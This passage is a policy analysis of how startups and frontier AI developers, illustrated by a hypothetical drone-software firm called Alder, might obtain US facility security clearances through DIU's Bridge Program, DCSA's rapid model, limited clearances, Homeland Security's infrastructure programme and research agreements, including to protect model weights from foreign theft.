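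Most of this help is for companies that already have defence contracts. DIU's *Bridge Program* limits the current services to DIU's portfolio companies and describes its aim as solving the problems they face after winning a defence contract. Alder has no DIU contract, so it could not use these services. The clearance plan would reach companies earlier.

Sarah Pearson, who leads the programme, previewed the plan at a conference on 10 September. As Vincent reports it, the process has five steps:

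1. DIU publishes a call for companies working in one area of technology.
2. A company applies by sharing information about what it can do, such as a product roadmap.
3. DIU gives the companies it selects a low-cost prototype contract and sponsors them for a clearance.
4. DCSA decides whether each company is eligible.
5. DIU "will hold the clearance" for a fixed period, the same for every company and probably longer than a year.

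The last step is loosely worded, because a facility clearance belongs to the company DCSA has examined and DIU cannot hold one on Alder's behalf. Pearson presumably meant that DIU would remain the sponsor and keep the contract running, so DCSA would have no reason to terminate the clearance for lack of need. Alder would have to find other classified work before the period ended.

Pearson's wording suggests that a 14-month period would begin with the clearance, which would be much more useful to Alder than one that began when it signed the contract. A startup whose managers have never held clearances can expect to wait about nine and a half months for Top Secret, so a period that began at signing would leave Alder less than five months after clearance to find its next sponsor.

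### The first call: drones at sea

The solicitation appears to have followed. DIU's *Work With Us* describes Classified Access to Address Critical Technologies (CLASS ACT), a programme that aims to give the department more nontraditional suppliers with Top Secret clearances. It seeks companies that can help counter unmanned systems in the maritime domain, such as drones that attack ships. DIU does not explicitly link CLASS ACT to Pearson's announcement, but its purpose and its single area of technology match those in the announcement.

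DIU refers applicants to instructions on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, but lists no current openings under the Bridge Program and does not name any companies it has accepted. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether the program works or how many companies DIU plans to sponsor.

The call is harder to satisfy than an ordinary sponsorship because it is set at the Top Secret level, which lengthens the managers' investigations and makes foreign ownership more of a problem. It also requires all of a company's key management personnel to be US citizens. A Canadian director could therefore make Alder ineligible for CLASS ACT, even if DCSA would ordinarily just exclude that director from classified information.

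### A contract that supplies the need

The plan Pearson announced relies on the breadth of the legitimate-need rule. Part 2004 counts almost any arrangement with an agency as a contract or agreement, so a prototype contract with DIU easily qualifies. The plan does not waive the rule, and DIU has no authority to do so.

But the contract must also require classified access, and Pearson's description leaves some doubt about whether it would. She said companies would share their capabilities and that DIU would give them a clearance "in exchange". Alder can write a product roadmap without seeing anything classified. If the roadmap were all that DIU wanted, the clearance would be a reward for work that didn't require one, and DCSA would have good grounds to reject the request.

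The plan makes better sense if the contract requires the classified conversations. Vincent reports that DIU wants companies to join them to understand what the military needs. For example, DIU's contract could require Alder to attend Top Secret briefings on how hostile drones have approached Navy ships, and then report which of the drones its model could recognise. The Navy's problem would be the government requirement, and Alder could not do the work without the briefings. DIU could state all this in the contract's security specification, and DCSA would then have an ordinary request to consider.

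DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has used this approach before under a confusingly similar name. DARPA (2022) agreed with startups that the ordinary process was circular and announced a pilot to bring more small companies into classified work. DARPA's *Bringing Classified Innovation to Defense and Government Systems (BRIDGES)* (2024) invited proposals from small businesses and nontraditional contractors without facility clearances, and offered classified workspaces run by MITRE.

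Companies that DARPA selected joined a consortium. DARPA then added each company to the consortium's existing agreement and its DD Form 254, and sent the form to DCSA with a sponsorship request. The companies had joined an agreement that already involved classified information, though they had not won a classified production contract. DIU could do something similar with a separate contract for each company.

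Joining a consortium does not entitle a company to a clearance. An industry association that only passed on unclassified Army notices could not help Alder get a clearance, because Alder would not need one to read them. BRIDGES members could get clearances because DARPA made them part of a classified arrangement.

It is also unclear how broad the clearance would be. DCSA can limit a clearance to a single contract or sponsor. If it did that here, Alder could attend DIU's briefings but could not use the clearance to compete for a classified Navy contract. DIU's stated aim of making more cleared companies available to the whole department suggests that it wants a broader clearance.

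### DCSA's rapid model

DCSA has designed a "rapid FCL model" for venture-backed startups that the department regards as critical suppliers of new technology. Blake Moore, the agency's chief operating officer, told the September conference that DCSA was working through the facility, personnel and infrastructure requirements in parallel. The agency also uses artificial intelligence and automation to review and prioritize cases.

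In the ordinary process, DCSA must approve a company's paperwork before the managers can file their investigation forms. Approval of any classified storage or computer system usually comes later. Under the rapid model, DCSA could investigate Alder's chief executive while still checking who owned Alder, and other officials could inspect Alder's proposed workspace at the same time.

Moore said the model had produced a "5-to-6X decrease" in the time these companies take to get a clearance. He based this on DCSA's work with the startups and, according to Vincent, with the Defense Intelligence Agency, which accredits most of the department's SCIFs. The claim cannot be checked because Vincent does not report a starting figure, the number of companies or which cases DCSA compared.

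Running three checks at the same time can cut the total time to a third at best, and only if all three take equally long. If one takes eight months and the others take one month each, the total falls from ten months to eight. A five- or sixfold cut would therefore also require making the checks much faster or overlapping more of the steps within each one.

The investigation of managers is the hardest part to shorten. Moore's claim would cut the estimated 288 days for a startup's first Top Secret clearance to between 48 and 58 days, but one manager's first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average. In the worst cases in MITRE's study, new companies with foreign ties waited up to three years. Even a fivefold cut to that wait would leave about 219 days, which is still less than the average for one manager.

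The claim could still be true of the companies DCSA has handled. Their managers may already have held clearances, as many former military officers do, or DCSA may have granted interim clearances and finished the investigations later. DCSA may also have moved them to the front of the queue, or Moore may have counted only the time DCSA spends on the company itself. A founder who has never held a clearance cannot rely on getting a result in two months.

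Moving some companies forward also does not shorten the queue. If adjudicators, who already had a backlog in March, decide the cases of Alder's managers first, managers at other companies wait longer. A fair test of the rapid model would measure waiting times for the other applicants as well as the startups.

### What Congress has enacted on shared workspaces

To help with infrastructure, Congress established a pilot programme for shared classified facilities in section 874 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, according to the industry spokesman Isaiah Rivers in the National Archives' *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026). The programme is meant to let small businesses, nontraditional contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work without each building its own facility.

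Rivers said that a small firm would no longer need a Top Secret facility clearance and could instead use another provider's classified system. This is misleading if he meant a clearance in the regulatory sense, because he also said that the firm would come under the DCSA centre that oversees companies with no classified material on site, and those companies are cleared. The firm does avoid the expense of having its own approved rooms and computers.

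The pilot was at an early stage in March, when Rivers asked the Defense Department which organisations had joined and what they had achieved. Jeffrey Spinnanger, speaking for the department, replied that existing policy allowed shared facilities and that the department had not changed any policy to create them. But he acknowledged that the policies did little to enable them.

The Federation of American Scientists has published draft legislation for a similar pilot, which would give companies a place to perform existing classified work. It would not solve Alder's problem, because Alder has a room but no classified work.

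Like Section 874 as Rivers described it, the department's newer Secure Space Network does not give a company a clearance before it has a need for one. *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* (Harper, 2026) reports plans for about 50 mobile SCIFs in the network. The Department of War says in its announcement that they could go to military bases or to APEX Accelerators, the centres that advise small businesses on selling to the government.

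Shared rooms could still make early clearances more useful. An industry representative at the March meeting described facilities taking 12 to 18 months to accredit. If a startup had to build its own SCIF after DCSA cleared it, most of a fixed sponsorship period could pass before it held a classified meeting on its own premises. With a shared room nearby, its engineers could start as soon as they were cleared and DIU had approved the arrangement.

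### The case for early sponsorship

The strongest reason to clear startups early is that they can't build the right product without knowing what the military needs, which is often classified. Working from public information, Alder might spend a year teaching its model to recognise small quadcopters approaching a ship. A classified briefing could reveal that the Navy already handles those well and is losing vessels to something that sits low in the water. Alder would have wasted the year, and the Navy would have one fewer product to choose from.

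An unclassified summary can sometimes solve this. The Navy could say that it cares most about surface drones without revealing how any attack succeeded. But a company often needs details to design a product, including what the Navy's sensors can detect and where they fail. An enemy would most like to know these same details, so the Navy can't put them in an unclassified summary.

Early sponsorship could also increase competition, because a startup that had already gone through the process could compete with cleared rivals on its product. Its investors would also learn of any DCSA objections to its ownership or managers early enough to make changes.

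However, DIU would become a gatekeeper. A company outside its chosen areas of technology would still have no sponsor, and might also have to compete with startups cleared with DIU's help. Pearson said she wanted to apply the criteria in a "pseudo-binary way", so that any company that met them would get sponsorship if DCSA approved. That would be fairer than picking favourites, provided that DIU published the criteria and could sponsor every company that met them.

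### The case against it

DCSA already completes far fewer security reviews than its rules require, and each startup in the Bridge Program would give it another company to review.

The size of this problem depends on numbers that DIU has not given. If it sponsored 100 companies a year, they would make up less than 1 per cent of the facilities DCSA oversees, but would be equal to nearly 9 per cent of the clearances DCSA issued in fiscal year 2025. DCSA could manage the extra inspections, especially as most of these startups would probably keep nothing classified on site, but it would find the extra work of processing new clearances harder to absorb.

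Some cleared companies would never win classified work. If Alder were one of them, a few briefings would be the only result of the government's investigations of its managers. Three Top Secret investigations cost $18,720 at fiscal year 2026 prices, not counting DCSA's staff time. That is a small sum in defense procurement, and some failures are inevitable if DIU sponsors companies before it knows whose product works. With a fixed period, someone at least has to ask whether the clearance is still necessary.

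After the clearance ended, Alder's staff would still know what they had learned. Their nondisclosure agreements would still bind them, but DCSA would no longer inspect their employer. DIU could reduce the risk by briefing companies in stages, starting with Secret information and saving the most sensitive details for those whose products looked promising. CLASS ACT's preference for Top Secret clearances suggests that the program may be intended to share a good deal of sensitive information from the beginning.

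A more serious worry is that the programme could weaken scrutiny. Officials are promoting it as a way to remove barriers, and one told the September conference that America's adversaries would not "pause the bombing while we get compliant." DCSA's reviewers could feel pressure to approve a startup even if its venture capital funds would not say where their money came from.

Parallel processing need not weaken the checks, since DCSA can ask all the same questions at once, and Pearson stressed that the decision remains the agency's. But it will waste some work. If DCSA checks ownership first and finds a foreign investor that Alder refuses to restrain, it can stop before investigating anyone. Under the rapid model, it may already have investigated three managers by then. DCSA should therefore use the model mainly for companies whose ownership is easy to trace, and handle the others in the old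 order.

DCSA could settle much of this argument by publishing how many rapid applicants it refused and how those it cleared compared with other new companies on later security violations. It should be able to collect these figures, and outsiders could use them to judge whether it had become less careful. For now, the strongest argument is for a small trial with a fixed end date, which is roughly what Pearson described.

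### Would a frontier developer qualify?

A frontier AI developer may well meet the legal conditions, because they depend less on size than the word "startup" suggests. DIU usually makes prototype agreements under 10 U.S.C. § 4022, a law that lets the department avoid many ordinary procurement rules. Pearson's "low-cost prototype contract" would fit that law, although she did not name it. As DIU explains in another of its calls, an agreement must meet one of these conditions:

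- a nontraditional defence contractor contributes significantly to the project;
- everyone taking part is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.

Under 10 U.S.C. § 3014, a "nontraditional" contractor is broadly a company of any size or age that has not, in the past year, performed a defence contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. Those standards do not apply to most sales of commercial products, so an AI developer with billions of dollars in revenue could be nontraditional. A developer that is not nontraditional could still qualify by paying a third of the cost.

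Such a company fits the programme's purpose less well. DIU has described the plan as help for venture-backed and other small businesses, and may reasonably prefer to give its limited places to companies that could not find another sponsor. Companies that already have agreements to put their AI on classified networks need DIU's help less. Companies with such agreements include Nvidia, Google and SpaceX, according to *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026).

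The first call is also limited to a particular military use, stopping drones at sea. A developer that offered only a general-purpose chatbot would have to show how the chatbot could help with that. The developer might propose a model that combined radar reports and video to warn a ship's crew, and DIU could then brief it on the classified details. A proposal to study the security of the developer's own model weights would fall outside the call.

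Ownership and management could be the largest obstacles. Frontier developers have taken money from foreign companies and sovereign funds, and some have founders or directors who are not US citizens. CLASS ACT's citizenship rule could exclude these developers before DCSA looked at anything else. DCSA would still have to address any foreign influence over those that met the rule, and investigating their managers at the same time would not shorten the negotiations with investors.

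Alder would be a better candidate if its managers were all US citizens and its investors were easy to identify. It already adapts models to sort drone footage, so it could offer DIU a specific product for ships and explain what classified information it needed to improve that product.

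## Can a developer with no classified work enter at all?

A developer with no classified work can enter the program only if a government agency gives it a task that requires classified information. The agency doesn't have to buy anything, and the task can be one that helps the developer protect its own models. But the developer can't qualify just by showing that its models are valuable or that spies want them.

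Suppose the Army had never contacted Alder, and Alder sells only commercial software. Its security team suspects that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal its model weights. Alder wants to read classified reports on how that service breaks into companies, and it wants the government to investigate the 50 employees with direct access to the weights. It might try six routes. Some could give it threat reports, but none is likely to get more than a few of the 50 employees investigated.

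### A limited clearance for one purpose

Section 117.9(m) provides for a limited facility clearance unrelated to foreign investors. Under the eCFR text, DCSA may let a contracting agency request one for "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance." The word "circumstance" might cover a company without a contract.

A limited clearance under Section 117.9(m) covers less than an ordinary one but is no easier to get. The agency must describe a compelling need, explain why the clearance should be limited and formally accept the risk. Alder must also meet the ordinary conditions, including the legitimate-need test and clearances for its managers. DCSA doesn't have to offer limited clearances.

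A cleared contractor could request an ordinary clearance for Alder, but it can't make this request. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security classification requirements and guidance* has one exception, for a company that already has limited eligibility, is free of foreign ownership, control or influence, and wants to bring in a subcontractor for the same purpose.

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) sponsored Alder to read its reports on one hacking group. Alder could see only the NSA's information about that group. If the FBI wanted to share its own reports with Alder, it would have to make a separate request, because DCSA confirms a limited clearance only to the agency that asked for it. DCSA would end the clearance once Alder no longer needed the reports.

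The government would investigate Alder's three required managers and whoever had to read the reports, perhaps half a dozen people in all. The investigations would take months, so this route suits a long-running threat better than an attack already under way.

### Homeland Security's critical infrastructure programme

On paper, Homeland Security's programme for critical infrastructure companies, which carries out Executive Order 13691 (2015), suits Alder much better. It accepts only companies that don't need to store classified information, have no other contract or agreement requiring access to it, and don't already hold a clearance. Alder meets all of these conditions without the Army job, which would have ruled it out.

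Homeland Security also does more of the work than DCSA does for ordinary contractors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP*, the department decides whether employees are eligible for personnel clearances and performs duties similar to those of a facility security officer. Alder would sign an agreement with the department and name a security contact, who would need to be eligible for access to classified information.

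The hard part for Alder would be showing that it is critical infrastructure. The eCFR's definition covers systems and assets, such as banks and power plants, so vital that their destruction or incapacity would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The definition is about losing a service, and Alder's service would keep running if a thief copied its weights.

Alder would do better to argue that hospitals and payment systems depend on its model and that an attacker could shut the model down. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could make that argument more convincingly. Information technology is one of the government's recognised critical infrastructure sectors, so AI developers aren't obviously outside the programme, though not every company in a recognised sector is vital.

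If Homeland Security accepted the argument, its reports could help Alder guard against theft as well as sabotage, because hackers can break in the same way for both. However, the programme covers only cybersecurity information, so it might exclude a report that a foreign intelligence service planned to bribe an Alder researcher. The department would clear only the employees who received the information, and would end Alder's access when Alder no longer needed it. If Alder won classified work, it would probably have to move to an ordinary clearance.

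The Defense Department has a program for sharing cyber threat information with contractors, but Alder couldn't use it to get a facility clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DoD's DIB CS Program requirements*, a company that wants to receive classified threat information electronically must already hold at least a Secret facility clearance, and it also needs an account for handling communications security material.

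### Consultants and second employers

If Alder can't be cleared, it also can't have an individual cleared as a consultant to read classified material on its behalf. The NISPOM defines a consultant as an individual whom a contractor pays directly for professional or technical help that requires classified access. In the manual, a "contractor" is an organisation that the government has already found eligible.

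Its chief scientist could consult for a cleared aerospace company, though, which would request her clearance because its own classified work required her help. If she were self-employed, DCSA would decide whether to assess her one-person business as an entity too. Her access would cover only the aerospace company's work and end when that work did. Much the same would apply to an Alder engineer with a second job at a cleared laboratory.

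Neither of them could bring classified information back to Alder. It would have some value to Alder that the government had investigated two people who work there, but Alder couldn't choose which two. If the aerospace company wanted a radar expert, it would have no reason to sponsor the systems administrator whom Alder worried about most.

### One-time briefings

An agency that urgently wants to warn Alder can brief one of the company's staff as an individual, outside the NISP. This is simpler because the agency doesn't need to sponsor Alder and DCSA doesn't need to examine the company's owners.

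The individual must still meet the usual conditions, including needing the information for an authorised government purpose. A warning can meet that condition more easily than it can meet the NISPOM's need test, because stopping a foreign spy is a government purpose even when the target is private. The agency decides what to disclose. Access ends with the briefing, but the recipient must still keep the information secret afterwards.

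The agency would do better to brief Alder's head of security than a board member. The recipient can't pass the warning on, and the head of security could cut off an access route or move the weights on her own authority.

The limit of this route is unclear. One conversation with one executive is clearly access for an individual. Monthly briefings for Alder's whole security team would be hard to distinguish from releasing classified information to the company, and the agency might struggle to explain why the NISP did not apply. Executive Order 13549 (2010), which Part 2004 leaves intact, gives Homeland Security a separate role in sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private sector bodies. That order could give the department a firmer basis for repeated briefings than an agency's general power over individual access.

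### Energy Department access permits

The NISPOM still defines an "access permittee" as the holder of a permit under the Energy Department's regulation 10 CFR Part 725. These permits are for people and companies that want Restricted Data on civil uses of nuclear energy for their own business. Applicants need no sponsor and apply directly to the department.

The definition survives, but the department may no longer issue the permits. Even if it does, they wouldn't solve Alder's problem, because Alder would learn about nuclear technology but nothing about the people trying to steal its weights. Because the permits are for civil uses, they also wouldn't help Alder check whether its chatbot gives away weapon designs.

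### Research and testing agreements

A research or testing agreement is the most promising route for a frontier developer, because it can lead to an ordinary facility clearance. Section 117.2 applies the NISPOM to classified information that the government releases under cooperative research and development agreements, among others. A federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property under such an agreement, but it cannot give the company money.

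The agency that signed the agreement would sponsor Alder, and the subject of the agreement would determine how useful the clearance was.

Suppose a government laboratory tests whether Alder's model can help attack a power grid, and Alder's engineers must study the classified test cases to fix the model. The engineers would have a need for access, but what they learn about attacks on power grids might have little to do with attacks on Alder.

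A joint project on protecting model weights would be more useful. The agency could supply classified reports on how foreign hackers steal large files, and Alder could design defences and test them on its own systems. The agency could then use those designs to protect the models on its own networks. Alder would need the reports it had wanted from the start in order to do the government's project.

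DCSA could terminate the clearance when the agreement ended, unless Alder had other classified work. Nor would the agreement justify investigating all 50 employees.

| Route | Who must ask | Need to show | Access that follows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited clearance | A contracting agency | A compelling need, as well as the ordinary legitimate need | That agency's information for one narrow purpose | When the need for that information ends |
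| Homeland Security programme | Homeland Security selects and sponsors the company | The company owns or operates critical infrastructure | Classified cybersecurity information, with no storage | When the need ends |
| Research or testing agreement | The agency that signs it, or a cleared contractor | The company's part requires classified information | What the agreement requires, possibly under an ordinary clearance | When the agreement ends, if no other classified work remains |
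| Consulting or a second job | The cleared company that needs the person | That company's classified work | Only the information for that work | When the work ends |
| One-time briefing | The agency chooses the person | An authorised government purpose | What the agency tells that person | When the briefing ends |
| Energy Department permit, if still available | The company itself | A use for the data in its own business | Restricted Data on civil nuclear energy | On the permit's terms |

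### What is known about current model testing

Several frontier developers already let the government test their models. If that testing requires them to see classified information, it could justify sponsoring them.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviews advanced models for national security risks. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary testing arrangements under the previous administration. The article doesn't mention officials giving classified information to the companies, or clearances for the companies' staff.

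Officials can use classified information to test a model without revealing that information to its developer. They could write questions based on classified knowledge of cyberattacks, put them to the model on a government computer and tell Alder only that its model had answered too many. Anthropic's 2024 evaluation with the Energy Department took place in a Top Secret setting, probably before DCSA cleared the company. That timing would be consistent with such an arrangement, although the Energy Department may have cleared some of Anthropic's staff itself.

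If the Center wanted Alder to study classified results, the Commerce Department would have to find a way to give Alder access. It could sponsor Alder with DCSA for a company clearance.

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, comes closer to classified exchange. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

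Under that phrase, officials could show the classified results to a cleared engineer or send an unclassified summary to an uncleared one. The order has no procedure for clearing developers or their employees.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Thirty days is far too short to clear a company. If Alder expected to discuss classified results, it would need a sponsor and a longer-term agreement well before it finished training the model.

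The order set an early August deadline for both the benchmarking process and the framework. That month, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new process remained confidential. The NSA's deputy director later declined to say which companies were taking part, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any developer has obtained a clearance through the framework.

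### The NSA's work with AI companies

The NSA says it is working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that are targeting "their models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Alder wants this kind of help, but the agency didn't mention classified briefings or clearances in its December 2026 statement.

Its conversations with the largest developers have probably involved some classified information. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work. NSA officials could hardly have explained in detail which government systems worried them without revealing classified information.

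This does not show that an uncleared developer can get such information from the NSA. The agency may have kept the discussion unclassified or spoken only to people with clearances. Anthropic, at least, had obtained a facility clearance before these talks.

The NSA may require people in the AI industry to hold clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. It may also demand the first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, or how the NSA would enforce a clearance rule.

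Under this proposal, researchers would need a clearance to continue their own company's work, even if they received no government secrets. Reuters notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Major companies and independent experts say that controls on this research would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

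The proposal would fit badly with the NISPOM, which does not provide for clearing researchers who see nothing classified. The NSA could avoid this problem by bringing the research under a government agreement. The government can classify information that a company produces for it, so the researchers might then need access to classified information, and their employer might need a facility clearance. A developer could enter the NISP this way, but it might lose the freedom to publish or sell its own discoveries.

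### Does protecting a company's own technology count?

Every possible route to a facility clearance depends on whether Alder's need to protect its unclassified weights can legally count as a government requirement for classified access.

The wording of § 117.9 weighs against Alder. The requirement must be a government's, and Alder's wish to keep its property is private. The rule also lets a sponsor act when a company must have classified access "to participate" in a contract or agreement, but a company guarding its own servers isn't participating in either.

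The special schemes also count against Alder. The government would hardly have needed a separate programme for critical infrastructure if any company with something worth stealing already qualified for an ordinary clearance. Energy Department permits are further evidence, because they show that officials knew how to write a rule based on a company's own business needs.

Alder could argue that defending frontier models has become part of the government's own work, and that Alder needs classified information to help. The argument starts with Part 2004, which defines contracts and agreements broadly enough to include government programmes. The June 2026 executive order makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries," and the NSA says it is already working with AI companies to do that.

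Alder could also cite § 117.2, which extends the NISPOM to classified information furnished outside any contract, licence, certificate or grant. This argument is weak because the provision covers information furnished to a "contractor", which by definition is already eligible. It requires a cleared company to protect such information but does not provide a way for an uncleared company to become eligible.

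The executive order doesn't settle the matter either. Its policy statement is very general, and a later section states that the order creates no enforceable right or benefit, so Alder couldn't use the order to make the NSA sponsor it.

Part 2004's definition is a much better basis, but only if an agency wants to use it. Suppose the NSA and Alder sign a memorandum under which Alder searches its network for signs of a particular hacking group and reports what it finds. The NSA would learn about the group's activity on a network it can't freely search itself, and Alder would need classified information about the group's methods to do the search. DCSA would then have evidence of a government requirement, an agreement and a need for access.

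The weights would still be private, and Alder would still benefit from protecting them. Neither fact should disqualify it, because companies with ordinary defence contracts benefit from their work too. Before the memorandum, Alder had no part in a government activity.

DCSA might still object, because its recent instructions refer to classified contracts and § 117.9 lets it judge whether access is consistent with national security interests. The NSA should therefore spell out in the memorandum what Alder must do and which classified information that work requires, since a general promise to "share threat information" would look like a favour to Alder.

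### Should the rule be relaxed?

Under the current rule, a developer's access to threat intelligence depends partly on its customers. A cleared defence contractor can receive classified warnings from the Defense Department's cyber programme, while a developer that avoids military work cannot, even if foreign spies want its models more. Some developers might take on defence work mainly to get the warnings.

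Defenders of the rule can reply that contractors receive this help because they hold government information. That explains the Defense Department's priorities, but it does not justify leaving other important companies uninformed. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the AI companies' work on encryption and use it to break codes. Such a theft would harm the whole country. But an agency that shares this fear can already write an agreement and sponsor the company, so the problem may be agencies' reluctance more than the rule.

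Some companies also want government vetting for its own sake, because a private employer can't search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign intelligence service. Personnel clearances are a poor way to provide it because they are ordinarily open only to US citizens and would miss many of the foreign researchers at AI companies. The government would also be investigating people who don't need access to classified information. If Congress wants the government to vet staff who can copy model weights, a separate law could cover both citizens and foreigners and set rules on privacy and appeals.

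Intelligence goes out of date while agencies look for a contract to justify sharing it, which is another argument for relaxing the rule. But a looser need test wouldn't speed up background investigations. Agencies would save more time by arranging clearances for a few security staff at each major developer before there is anything urgent to share.

The usual worry about leaks from newly cleared companies is greater for AI companies, because the NSA says foreign intelligence services are already targeting them. This is a serious objection to letting Alder keep classified files in San Francisco, but a weaker one to letting three or four Alder employees read them at a government building.

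A relaxed rule would also be hard to limit. Drug companies, chip designers and battery makers have valuable technology too, and DCSA already falls far behind on its inspections. The government could limit the change to developers of covered frontier models, who are likely to be few. But the NSA sets the threshold for covered models by measuring cyber capabilities, so a model that was outstanding at designing materials could be well worth stealing and still fall below it. The benchmarking process is also classified, so a rejected company might not be able to find out why.

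Relying on classified warnings could also expose a developer to pressure, because an agency could threaten to withhold them in a dispute over something else. Anthropic's exclusion from defence work shows how quickly relations can change, and the NSA's cryptography proposal shows that officials may want to use clearances to control research. A developer can ask DCSA to terminate its clearance, but might hesitate to give up information it depended on. This is a strong argument against making clearances compulsory for AI research, but a weaker one against offering them, because a developer that refused would be no worse informed than it is now.

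Finally, the government can often help without disclosing secrets. Lotz links to a public advisory from September 2026 about China-based AI companies maliciously distilling American models, that is, training rival models on their outputs. But attackers can read a public advisory too, so officials have to leave out details that would reveal how the government found them. Alder would still need someone with a clearance to get those details.

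On balance, the government should keep the need test and use the flexibility it already has. An agency that wants to help a frontier developer could write an agreement with a defined task, a short list of readers and an end date, then request a limited clearance for the developer. The developer would get the information for that task without becoming eligible for unrelated secrets, and DCSA would have only a few more companies to oversee.

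Agencies are more likely to sponsor such a developer if they know that DCSA will accept the request. DCSA could issue an Industrial Security Letter saying whether an agreement to detect or study attacks on a company's own models can establish a need for access to classified information. The Department of Homeland Security could announce whether it considers any frontier AI services critical infrastructure, so that developers know whether its programme is open to them.
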